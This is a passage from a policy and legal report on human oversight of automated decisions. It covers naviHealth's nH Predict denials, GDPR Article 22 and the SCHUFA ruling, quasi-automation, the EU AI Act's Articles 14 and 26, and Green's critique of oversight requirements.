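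The penalties also favoured following the prediction. A case manager could be fired for too many extra days. An insurer that lost an appeal only had to pay what it already owed, Huberty told senators. Case managers also had to face the families, and some screamed at Lynch over decisions on which a physician had the final say. Her position resembled Elish's moral crumple zone, though the company punished her for resisting the system rather than for the system's mistakes.

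### The insurers' case for prediction

UnitedHealth says that medical directors make every adverse decision and base it on Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth describes nH Predict as a guide that helps families and nursing homes plan for a patient's return home. A spokesperson said that the 1 per cent target was one of several performance measures, and that missing it led supervisors to look for reasons but did not affect any individual patient's care.

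There are good reasons to want a length-of-stay prediction. For decades, nursing homes increased their profits by keeping patients as long as Medicare would pay. Most people would rather be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. A family that knows the likely discharge date can install a ramp or arrange help in time. Several former naviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the tool helped them understand what patients needed, but blamed managers for how the company applied it.

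Insurers also defend the wider practice of reviewing care before they pay for it. Lisa Grabert, a health policy researcher, told senators in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Examining Health Care Denials and Delays in Medicare Advantage* (2023) that members accept these reviews in return for extra benefits. She cited an official estimate that a bill changing the rules on advance approval would cost $16.2 billion over ten years. That is a serious cost to taxpayers, but the total does not measure how much of the extra care patients would need.

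Automation can also speed up approvals. The head of the insurer Alignment Health told Congress that its system automatically approves more than 90 per cent of requests for advance approval, according to RISE Health's *Congressional hearing on MA renews calls for prior authorization reform*. Requiring a clinician to sign off on every decision would slow these approvals without protecting anyone from a wrongful denial.

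The case for nH Predict in particular is weaker, because naviHealth has published no study of its accuracy. A paper by company executives reported average savings of more than 20 per cent per episode of care, but savings alone do not show that patients recovered just as well. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches bias in algorithms, points out that length of stay depends on more than biology, because patients also leave when they run out of money or their insurance stops paying. If naviHealth's database includes people whose coverage ended too soon, their short stays will make predictions for later patients shorter.

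### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In November 2023, UnitedHealth members and the estates of members who had died filed a class action in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the insurer used nH Predict in place of physicians, that it threatened to fire employees who did not follow the tool, and that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) notes that the insurer denies any use of nH Predict. This is hard to reconcile with naviHealth's description of the tool as a planning guide, unless the denial refers only to coverage decisions.

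The 90 per cent figure is not the tool's error rate. The health research organisation KFF presented data to the Senate subcommittee showing that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 2 million of 35 million requests for advance approval in 2021. Patients appealed 11 per cent of the refusals and insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of those, so only about 9 per cent of all refusals were reversed. Some people who did not appeal probably had weaker cases, while others were too ill to pursue strong ones, so these figures do not show how many of the remaining refusals were wrong.

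In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled on the insurer's motion to dismiss. Medicare patients must normally complete four levels of appeal before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. He waived the requirement because of the harm they alleged and because they argued that the appeals were futile. They claimed that the insurer issued a new denial whenever a patient won and paid the few claims that reached the last stages, so that no case got to court.

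He then dismissed five of the seven claims, because federal standards displace most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived, because the court could resolve them by reading the insurance documents. In those documents, the insurer promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The contract claim therefore depends on whether people or a tool made the decisions. The insurer can answer that a physician approved each denial, and the plaintiffs will have to persuade the court that approving a denial is different from making the decision.

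For this ruling, the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, so he made no finding about how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. In March 2025, while the two contract claims were still pending, the insurer's lawyer, Pappas (2025), asked permission to seek reconsideration or clarification of the ruling.

### Laws that require a clinician

Lawmakers and regulators have responded mainly by requiring a qualified person to make or review denials.

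| Measure | Adopted | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Medicare Advantage rule | 2023 | Insurers must decide on "the circumstances of the specific individual" |
| California SB 1120 | 2024 | "Only" a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity |
| Texas SB 815 | 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" |
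| Arizona HB 2175 | 2025 | A medical director must review each denial and use independent judgement |
| Medicare's WISeR programme | 2025 | "Licensed clinicians, not machines" make the final decision to refuse |

Requiring a physician's decision would probably not have helped Walter, because a medical director had already given an opinion against her. Medicare already required a physician's review before an insurer could refuse care on medical grounds. The state laws also probably can't be applied to Medicare Advantage plans, because of the same federal standards that defeated most of the Lokken claims, so they mainly protect people with other kinds of insurance.

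The wording still matters for those people. California also requires the reviewer to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's circumstances, and Walter would have had a stronger argument under that rule than under the requirement for a licensed reviewer. The Texas wording could cover a denial that rests partly on a length-of-stay estimate, but an insurer would reply that the tool only informed the physician. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement addresses the problem at naviHealth most directly, though an inspector couldn't check it from a signature alone.

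The federal rule does apply to plans like Walter's. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told STAT that insurers may use software to help predict the length of a stay, but that "prediction alone" cannot justify ending payment. A clinician must first reassess the patient. The headline of Slashdot's *AI Cannot Be Used To Deny Health Care Coverage*, a repost of a news report on a later CMS memo, overstates the rule, since insurers may still use a prediction alongside other evidence. The medical director in Walter's case could have argued that the estimate was only one reason for the denial.

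The requirement for a proper reassessment is the part of the rule most likely to have changed Walter's result, because it would have had to address her pain and her inability to use the toilet alone. But a court had already held in 1987, in *Fox v. Bowen*, that nursing home patients were entitled to an individualised assessment that blanket rules could not replace. Walter still lost her coverage 32 years later, so the rule's value depends on whether auditors compare denials with the medical notes. CMS began such audits in January 2024. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), which represents patients, says repeated terminations after successful appeals were still a problem in April 2026, though its cases do not give a national rate.

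WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, extends this kind of review to traditional Medicare. Since January 2026, private companies in six states have used AI and other tools to help screen requests for certain procedures, such as some knee operations. The programme does not cover nursing home stays. The companies receive a share of Medicare's savings, so the clinicians who must approve refusals work for firms that gain from refusing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that approval rates in Texas are far below the roughly 92 per cent in Medicare Advantage, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. CMS chose procedures it considers prone to waste, so a lower rate does not prove that requests were wrongly refused.

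### Other remedies

Some advocates want tighter limits on the tools themselves. Lipschutz's *Testimony* (2026) to a House subcommittee supported the Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act. Without nH Predict, nobody could have cited a predicted stay of 16.6 days against Walter. But an insurer with a fixed budget would still save money by ending stays early, and could instead give its staff a target for average length of stay.

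A ban on conformity targets would address the pressure that Lynch described more directly. It would not have helped Walter, whose denial came before the known targets, but it might have helped patients in 2023. Regulators would have to define the ban broadly, because a company could get a similar result by ranking case managers on average stay or number of appeals. Supervisors would still need to notice a case manager who never sends anyone home, and could do so by reviewing a sample of files.

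Publishing how often reviewers depart from the prediction would help regulators find reviewers who rubber-stamp it. A rate close to zero could also mean that the tool is accurate, so regulators would also need to know how often patients win on appeal. Both rates would have to come with the number of denials and appeals, since an insurer can improve its record by discouraging appeals. Patients need more information too. Huberty (2023) told senators in *Testimony for the United States Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations* that the first notice patients receive gives no reasons for the denial and arrives only two days before coverage ends. If Walter had seen the estimate at the start, her doctors could have challenged it before the insurer acted on it.

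A minimum review time would make it harder to approve denials in bulk, but a physician can leave a file open without reading it. Limits on workload might do more. The case manager with 27 patients had recently had 40, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly. A rule could also require physicians to write down which facts in the notes support a denial. This would take little time in a clear case but would have been difficult to do honestly in Walter's.

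Repeated denials need a separate rule. NaviHealth said that it sometimes issued a new denial because an obstacle to discharge, such as the lack of a ramp, had been resolved, and sometimes because it disagreed with the appeal reviewer. Regulators could allow the first kind of denial and forbid the second by requiring evidence of a change since the patient won the appeal.

Continued payment until a judge had ruled would have helped Walter most. She would have kept her savings even if the medical director had made the same mistake. This remedy would be expensive, because patients would have a reason to appeal every denial and insurers would pay for some unnecessary weeks. A limit on how long payments continue would reduce that cost and give insurers a reason to want appeals decided in days instead of a year.

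## Credit scores and laws on solely automated decisions

A lender refused a loan to a German applicant, called OQ in court papers, after SCHUFA, a private company that rates consumers' creditworthiness, sent it negative information about her. OQ had more trouble finding out who had decided against her than Frances Walter, whose insurer could name a physician who had found that she no longer qualified for care. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes what happened when OQ asked for an explanation.

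SCHUFA calculates a score by placing a person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did. It told OQ her score and outlined its method, but refused to tell her which facts it had used or how much weight each carried, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The lender could in turn attribute its decision to the score, and lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

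OQ also believed that some of the data about her was wrong and wanted SCHUFA to erase it. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in 2020. She then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The answer depended on a restriction that dates back to 1978.

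### "Solely" from 1978 to the GDPR

France's data protection law of January 1978 barred judges from relying at all on an automated profile in rulings that assessed someone's behaviour. Public bodies and private companies could use such a profile, provided that it was not the only basis for their decision. European lawmakers later adopted this weaker limit in Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work.

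The European Commission had explained its reasons in a 1992 draft of the directive. It feared automation bias, in which a computer's result seems so objective that human decision-makers abdicate responsibility. But that bias can arise only when a person makes the decision, and Article 15 covered only decisions made without one, so it did not address the problem the Commission had described.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, kept the word "solely". It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain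 human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that binds organisations even if nobody invokes it.

A person who is refused credit by a website within seconds therefore has useful rights. But if a clerk opens the same file, sees the same score and clicks "refuse", the lender can argue that Article 22 does not apply. The applicant can still ask for a copy of the data and have mistakes corrected, but may have no right under Article 22 to a review of the decision or an explanation of how the score was used.

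### Wagner on quasi-automation

Wagner (2019) argues in *Liable, but Not in Control* that this gap is general, because most regulation governs either human or machine agency and so misses decisions that both make. He calls the underlying assumption that either a person or a machine must be at fault "binary liability". A company can then escape the rules on automation through quasi-automation, by adding a person who has no real influence.

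One of Wagner's examples is border policing, where software searches passenger records and social media data for likely criminals. Officers can in theory ignore a match, but Wagner thinks they search whoever the software selects, partly because the police use the results to test and adjust it. Officers are personally liable for a wrongful search, but no comparable rules apply to the developers. His evidence that officers follow every match is thin, since it comes largely from conversations with people who know the field. His case is stronger for Facebook's outsourced moderators, who had a few seconds for each image and saw only those that software had passed on to them.

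Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. The person has little time, few qualifications for the task, little support or incomplete information. They have to adapt to the system, they carry heavy liability if it fails, and they lack the authority to change the result or seldom use it. He would apply the rules for full automation wherever the person's role falls below a minimum standard. Employers would then have to either give staff time and training or accept those rules.

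Heavy liability and rare disagreement with the tool are unreliable signs, taken alone, that a person has little discretion. A surgeon carries heavy liability and has a great deal of discretion, and a reviewer who seldom disagrees may have an accurate tool. The time available for review is more informative, because nobody can weigh a loan application in five seconds, however accurate the score is.

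### Decisions made in stages

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale identified another difficulty. Article 22 refers to "a decision", but organisations often reach a result in several stages, only some of which are automated. Suppose a lender's software approves the 500 strongest of 1,000 applications, refuses the 200 weakest and sends the remaining 300 to staff, who consider them carefully. The lender can truthfully say that people review difficult cases, but nobody reviewed the 200 refused applications, and the careful review of the other 300 does not help those 200 applicants.

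An early automated stage can also settle the result before anyone sees the file. If software has already limited an applicant to the most expensive loan, even a conscientious employee who then approves or refuses that loan has no say over the price. Binns and Veale point out that it is unclear where in such a sequence the decision lies. It is also unclear whether a stage is "significant" whenever it could harm the applicant or only when it does. The software in the example treats all 1,000 people in the same way, but only some of them get less than they asked for. Two years before the CJEU had to interpret the law, Binns and Veale doubted that courts could do so clearly, fairly and consistently across many realistic cases.

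### Why the Court called the score a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU concluded that the word was broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA produced that result by profiling, so the score was solely automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score significantly affected the applicant even though SCHUFA itself did not refuse the loan.

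The Court therefore ruled in December 2023 that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a third party "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Its practical reason was the problem OQ had faced. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency holding the information would have no duty to explain it, and the lender might have to explain its refusal without that information.

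The judgment does not change the meaning of "solely". The Court held that software alone had made the decision at an earlier stage, so it did not have to examine how carefully bank staff considered each case. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering scores even where bank employees took part, because they followed the score almost every time. That is a fair inference, though the Court did not find that any employee had rubber-stamped a refusal. The main consequence for business, as Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, is that the agency as well as the lender must now comply with Article 22.

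An agency in this position needs one of the three exceptions. Germany had a law on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it met the requirements for an exception, because it regulated the use of a score and not its calculation. The CJEU left the question to that court. If the German law did not meet the requirements, SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition.

### Three lenders and one score

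The ruling gives no percentage for "strongly". Suppose three lenders each receive 1,000 applications from people the same agency has given a low score.

| How often the lender follows a low score | Refusals out of 1,000 | Is the agency's score a decision under Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | Yes |
| Usually | 800 | Unclear |
| Rarely | 100 | Probably not |

The easy case is a lender that always follows the score. The agency's legal position is then the same whether or not an employee signs the refusals. The lender's own position may depend on the employee's involvement, because if its software issues the refusals without any, the lender is making solely automated decisions too.

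For the lender that usually follows the score, the agency can argue that the 200 approvals show real discretion, perhaps because staff accepted payslips or a guarantor. An applicant can reply that the score still played what the Court called a "determining role" for the other 800. The facts before the Court were closer to 1,000 refusals than to 800, so a national court could rule for either side.

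Even at the lender that rarely follows the score, one of the 100 people refused may have lost the loan solely because of it. A test based on a lender's general practice can miss that person. It can also include someone at the second lender whose file an employee studied for an hour.

Counting refusals also does not show whether staff relied on the score or merely agreed with it. If the second lender's staff would have refused 780 of the 800 without seeing the score, it changed only 20 results. Finding out requires observing what staff do without the score or when it is wrong, as De-Arteaga and colleagues could because of the software fault in Pittsburgh. Lenders seldom run such a test, and applicants have no way to run one.

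The agency sends all three lenders the same score, calculated in the same way, but its legal duties depend on how each lender uses the score, which it cannot see. It can ask its clients, and after the ruling SCHUFA reported that most of them considered its score important but not usually decisive alone. But clients had good reason to give that answer, so an agency that wanted to be safe would treat every score as a decision.

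The same reasoning would apply to other arrangements in which one company predicts and another decides. NaviHealth was a separate company from the insurer when it estimated Frances Walter's stay at 16.6 days. If an insurer in the EU ended payments based on such an estimate, the patient could argue that the estimate was itself a decision.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the refusal puzzled her, especially because her score was good. An Austrian court held that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The court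 that had to enforce this ruling then asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the February 2025 judgment, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the applicant can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since few people could understand it. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law may not set a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

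This would have helped OQ, because SCHUFA had refused to tell her the weights. The agency might have had to tell her that one fewer credit card would have raised her score by a certain amount. But it could not have promised her the loan, because it does not set the lender's threshold or know what else the lender considers. The more two parties share a decision, the less of it either can explain. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new, simpler score built on twelve criteria, which consumers can look up and add up for themselves.

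### What regulators count as meaningful involvement

Regulators have tried to stop companies from avoiding the rules by adding a token human reviewer. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities since replaced by the European Data Protection Board, issued the main EU guidance in 2017. As Wagner quotes the guidance, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the available data. If an employee routinely applies a profile without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

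The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can issue regulations that define the phrase further. More decisions may count as automated under this definition, but the Act also relaxes the rule by allowing most of them as long as the organisation informs people and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tight restrictions remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

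In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, tells reviewers to weigh and interpret a system's recommendation and to consider other factors. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. The organisation must therefore keep evidence of the assessment, which is sensible because only the organisation can do so.

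California's privacy regulator completed its rules in 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 2027. That part applies to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered scores that a human reviewer used as a primary factor, which would have come close to the CJEU's position, but the regulator dropped that provision. Much lending is outside the rules in any case, because California's privacy law exempts financial data that a federal statute covers.

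A loan officer might spend two minutes on each file, have full authority to approve it and agree with the score 97 per cent of the time. In California, whether this counts as an automated decision depends largely on the officer understanding the score and looking at other information. The British regulator would want notes proving that the officer made a genuine assessment. Under the European guidance, a lender would struggle to show that the decision was not solely automated if the officer saw only the score and not the data behind it. None of the three regimes sets a minimum time or rate of disagreement, so two minutes might be enough in all of them. Their definitions of human involvement are still stricter than those in the American laws that require only a licensed clinician's signature on a denial.

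### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft for the member states' governments, reproduces the proposed wording. It would replace the right "not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make them only under the three existing exceptions. The CJEU already read the article as a prohibition with exceptions, so this part of the proposal would have changed less than it seems to.

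The change to the contract exception mattered more. It would have let a decision count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, a regulator can argue that automation is not necessary if an employee could have assessed the application. Given enough time, an employee nearly always could, so on a strict reading the exception almost never applies. The Commission wanted to give lenders certainty. Under the proposal, lenders could have automated every refusal, though applicants would have kept the right to human intervention afterwards. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it would not have addressed quasi-automation, though some companies might have stopped using a token reviewer.

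The member states' draft of 20 February 2026 dropped the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. By contrast, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) criticises the Council for trimming the legislation and leaving more for regulators to interpret. That criticism is of the Council's approach to the package in general, but the contract exception is a good example, since the meaning of "necessary" there remains unsettled.

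The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* nor Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) mentions a change to Article 22, which suggests that the February deletion survived. In late November, negotiations still could not proceed because the European Parliament had not adopted its own position. Parliament could still adopt the Commission's wording, but until the institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies as it did when OQ complained.

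### For and against a bright line

A bright-line test applies the rules on automation only where no person takes part in the decision. It is easy to check, and a bank can tell which rules will apply before it launches a product. Applying "draws strongly" requires analysing thousands of a lender's files, which neither OQ nor SCHUFA had. If relying too much on a score is prohibited, a lender unsure how much is too much might also stop using a score that made its decisions more accurate and less dependent on which employee handled the file.

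The objection is that a company can avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by adding very little human work. If an online lender refused 10,000 applications a month, a clerk who spent 20 seconds confirming each refusal would need about 56 hours, or roughly a week and a half of full-time work. The lender could then claim that its decisions were no longer solely automated, although its applicants would be no better off. A competitor that was open about its automation would have heavier duties. Regulators can answer that a token review doesn't count, but then they have to judge whether a review is genuine, and the rule no longer draws a clear line.

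The objection is the stronger argument where the right at stake is an explanation or a second look. Lawmakers can attach these to something easier to establish than the degree of automation, such as the refusal itself. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give applicants the main reasons for refusing credit, whether an employee or a computer made the decision. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, goes part of the way. It entitles consumers to an explanation and a human review when a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of their data. (Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, does not depend on the word "solely" either.)

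Under the directive, someone in OQ's position can ask the lender for an explanation without first proving how much the lender relied on the score. The lender will still need SCHUFA's help to explain the score, but it is better placed than OQ was to insist on that help because it pays SCHUFA.

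## The duty of human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes credit scoring as high-risk, along with many uses of AI in hiring, education, policing and public benefits. Its duties for these systems apply whether or not the software decides alone. As the law firm Arthur Cox points out, the European Commission's draft guidelines take the view that human involvement does not affect the classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. On that view, a bank could not avoid these duties by hiring a clerk to confirm refusals. The Act exempts some tools that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that only prepare files, but never tools that profile people.

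If a bank buys software that recommends approving or refusing each loan, and a loan officer makes the final decision, the Act calls the software company the provider and the bank the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign it to a suitable person. Neither article places a legal duty on the loan officer.

### What the provider must build

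The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated wording of July 2026, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the bank's software might hold back every refusal until the officer has opened the file, or its instructions might require the bank to show officers the payslips before the recommendation.

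Article 14 then lists what the overseer must be able to do.

| The overseer must be able to | A possible example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The officer knows that the software is less accurate for self-employed applicants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training shows the officer cases in which the software was wrong |
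| Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows whether "72" is a probability or a rank |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer approves a loan that the software recommended refusing |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | The officer halts all recommendations after noticing corrupted data |

The provider must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a regulator will have to judge how much is enough. The item on automation bias is the least demanding, because an officer can be aware of a tendency to rely too much on the software and still do so.

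The legal scholar Melanie Fink groups the requirements under the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment, according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). A software company can do a lot about comprehension and can give the officer an override button, but it has much less control over the environment. If the bank gives each officer 200 files a day, officers will not have time to read them, however well the screen is designed.

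### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has an additional rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on camera with a database of photographs. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The rule is there because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person identified, according to the Act's preamble, in an extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

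In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a blurred image from a shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor for the shop, and she picked out Williams. She had not seen the theft, only the same video. Her choice seemed to corroborate the match, but it relied on the same poor image.

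Two reviewers can make the same mistake. Suppose each accepts a false match 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will accept it only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they look at the same image and already know the software's result, their errors will tend to coincide, and the figure could be close to 20 per cent. Article 14's requirement that the reviewers check the match separately is therefore as important as the number of reviewers.

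The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, so the authorities that can arrest or deport someone may not need a second reviewer. Article 26 forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded footage. But the Detroit police could have said that they also relied on the contractor, so "solely" would have been as easy to get around as in credit decisions. In a 2024 legal settlement with Williams, they agreed to a more direct restriction, which bars arrests based on a face match alone or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

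### What the employer or agency must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must follow the provider's instructions, make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. An employer must tell its workers before using such a system on them.

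Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. All deployers can decide how to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

That freedom matters in a company like naviHealth, whose case managers could ask for more days but had to meet a 1 per cent target. Article 26 leaves open whether someone who may lose their job for asking has the "necessary authority". It does not mention targets, workload or the time available for each case, though a regulator could reasonably treat all three as part of "necessary support".

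The penalties fall on companies and agencies. A company that breaches either article can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In this respect the Act avoids making the overseer a moral crumple zone, though an employer can still discipline the overseer under its own rules.

### The postponement and the unfinished guidance

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing them entered into force six days earlier. The postponement covers both Article 14 and Article 26, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products,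 such as medical devices.

Providers do not yet have official guidance on how to comply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) only help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. They are not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties themselves. It published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

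A draft European technical standard is more specific about what oversight should involve. The German standards body published it in August and invited comments until 7 October 2026 (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). Its table of contents divides oversight into reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds and monitoring continuously. The draft also has sections on how quickly a person must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible, how to test for automation bias, and how to keep the reviewers of a face match independent. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers, according to a companion draft on logging (CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). An international guide to human oversight is also in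 draft (DIN's *Information technology* (2025)).

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that the bank's software has an override button and that the loan officer attended a course. To learn whether the officer catches mistakes, the inspector would have to plant some wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the officer accepted.

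### Green's survey of 41 policies

The AI Act is one of many policies that rely on a person to make an algorithm acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world and sorted them by the principle each emphasises.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
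|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition |

The counts describe only the policies he collected, not policies worldwide, because he found the documents through searches, news stories and earlier research. Ten of them concern criminal risk scores or the Allegheny child protection tool. His argument does not depend on the counts. He claims that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms, and that most of the evidence suggests they cannot.

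Green's objection to the first group is that a token reviewer technically satisfies the rule, a problem also seen in the credit cases. He argues that discretion does not solve the problem because people often use it badly. London police officers judged face matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores supported release, and several studies found them harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

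The policies that call for "meaningful" oversight do not define it, but Green finds three recurring elements: the power to override, an understanding of the algorithm, and consideration of all the relevant information. People in most courts and agencies already have the power to override. Explanations are supposed to help people understand the algorithm, but in experiments they have sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias makes people less likely to consider all the relevant information, and it persists even when they have been trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

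Green then argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making faulty tools look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but allowed judges to consult it at sentencing because they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because judges have no reason to see a score that may not change any sentence, and if a score may change one, the court needed to know whether it was good enough to do so. He recommends improving an algorithm that needs frequent overrides or no longer using it.

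Oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use a system. By promising oversight, agencies can take credit for an algorithm's precision and blame employees for its errors. After Williams's arrest, all three companies behind the face-matching system blamed the people who used it. Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the police disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. They had certainly investigated badly, but the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and Green argues that those who chose to introduce it were more responsible for the arrest than those who used it.

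### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

An overseer improves decisions only if the mistakes they correct outnumber the correct decisions they spoil. Suppose the bank's software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A loan officer who catches half of the errors and overrides 5 per cent of the correct recommendations will fix 50 decisions and spoil 45, for a small gain. If the provider then improves the software so that only 20 recommendations are wrong, the same officer, working at the same rates, will fix 10 and spoil 49, so the oversight now makes decisions worse overall. This is part of what Green means when he says that checking a prediction can be harder than making one.

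Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested how well people do this in a series of online experiments. In one, published in 2019, 554 people each read descriptions of 25 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Some, chosen at random, also saw a risk model's estimate. Seeing it made their predictions more accurate, but they still did worse than the model alone, and they could not tell how accurate either the model or their own judgement was. The model's estimates also raised their predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

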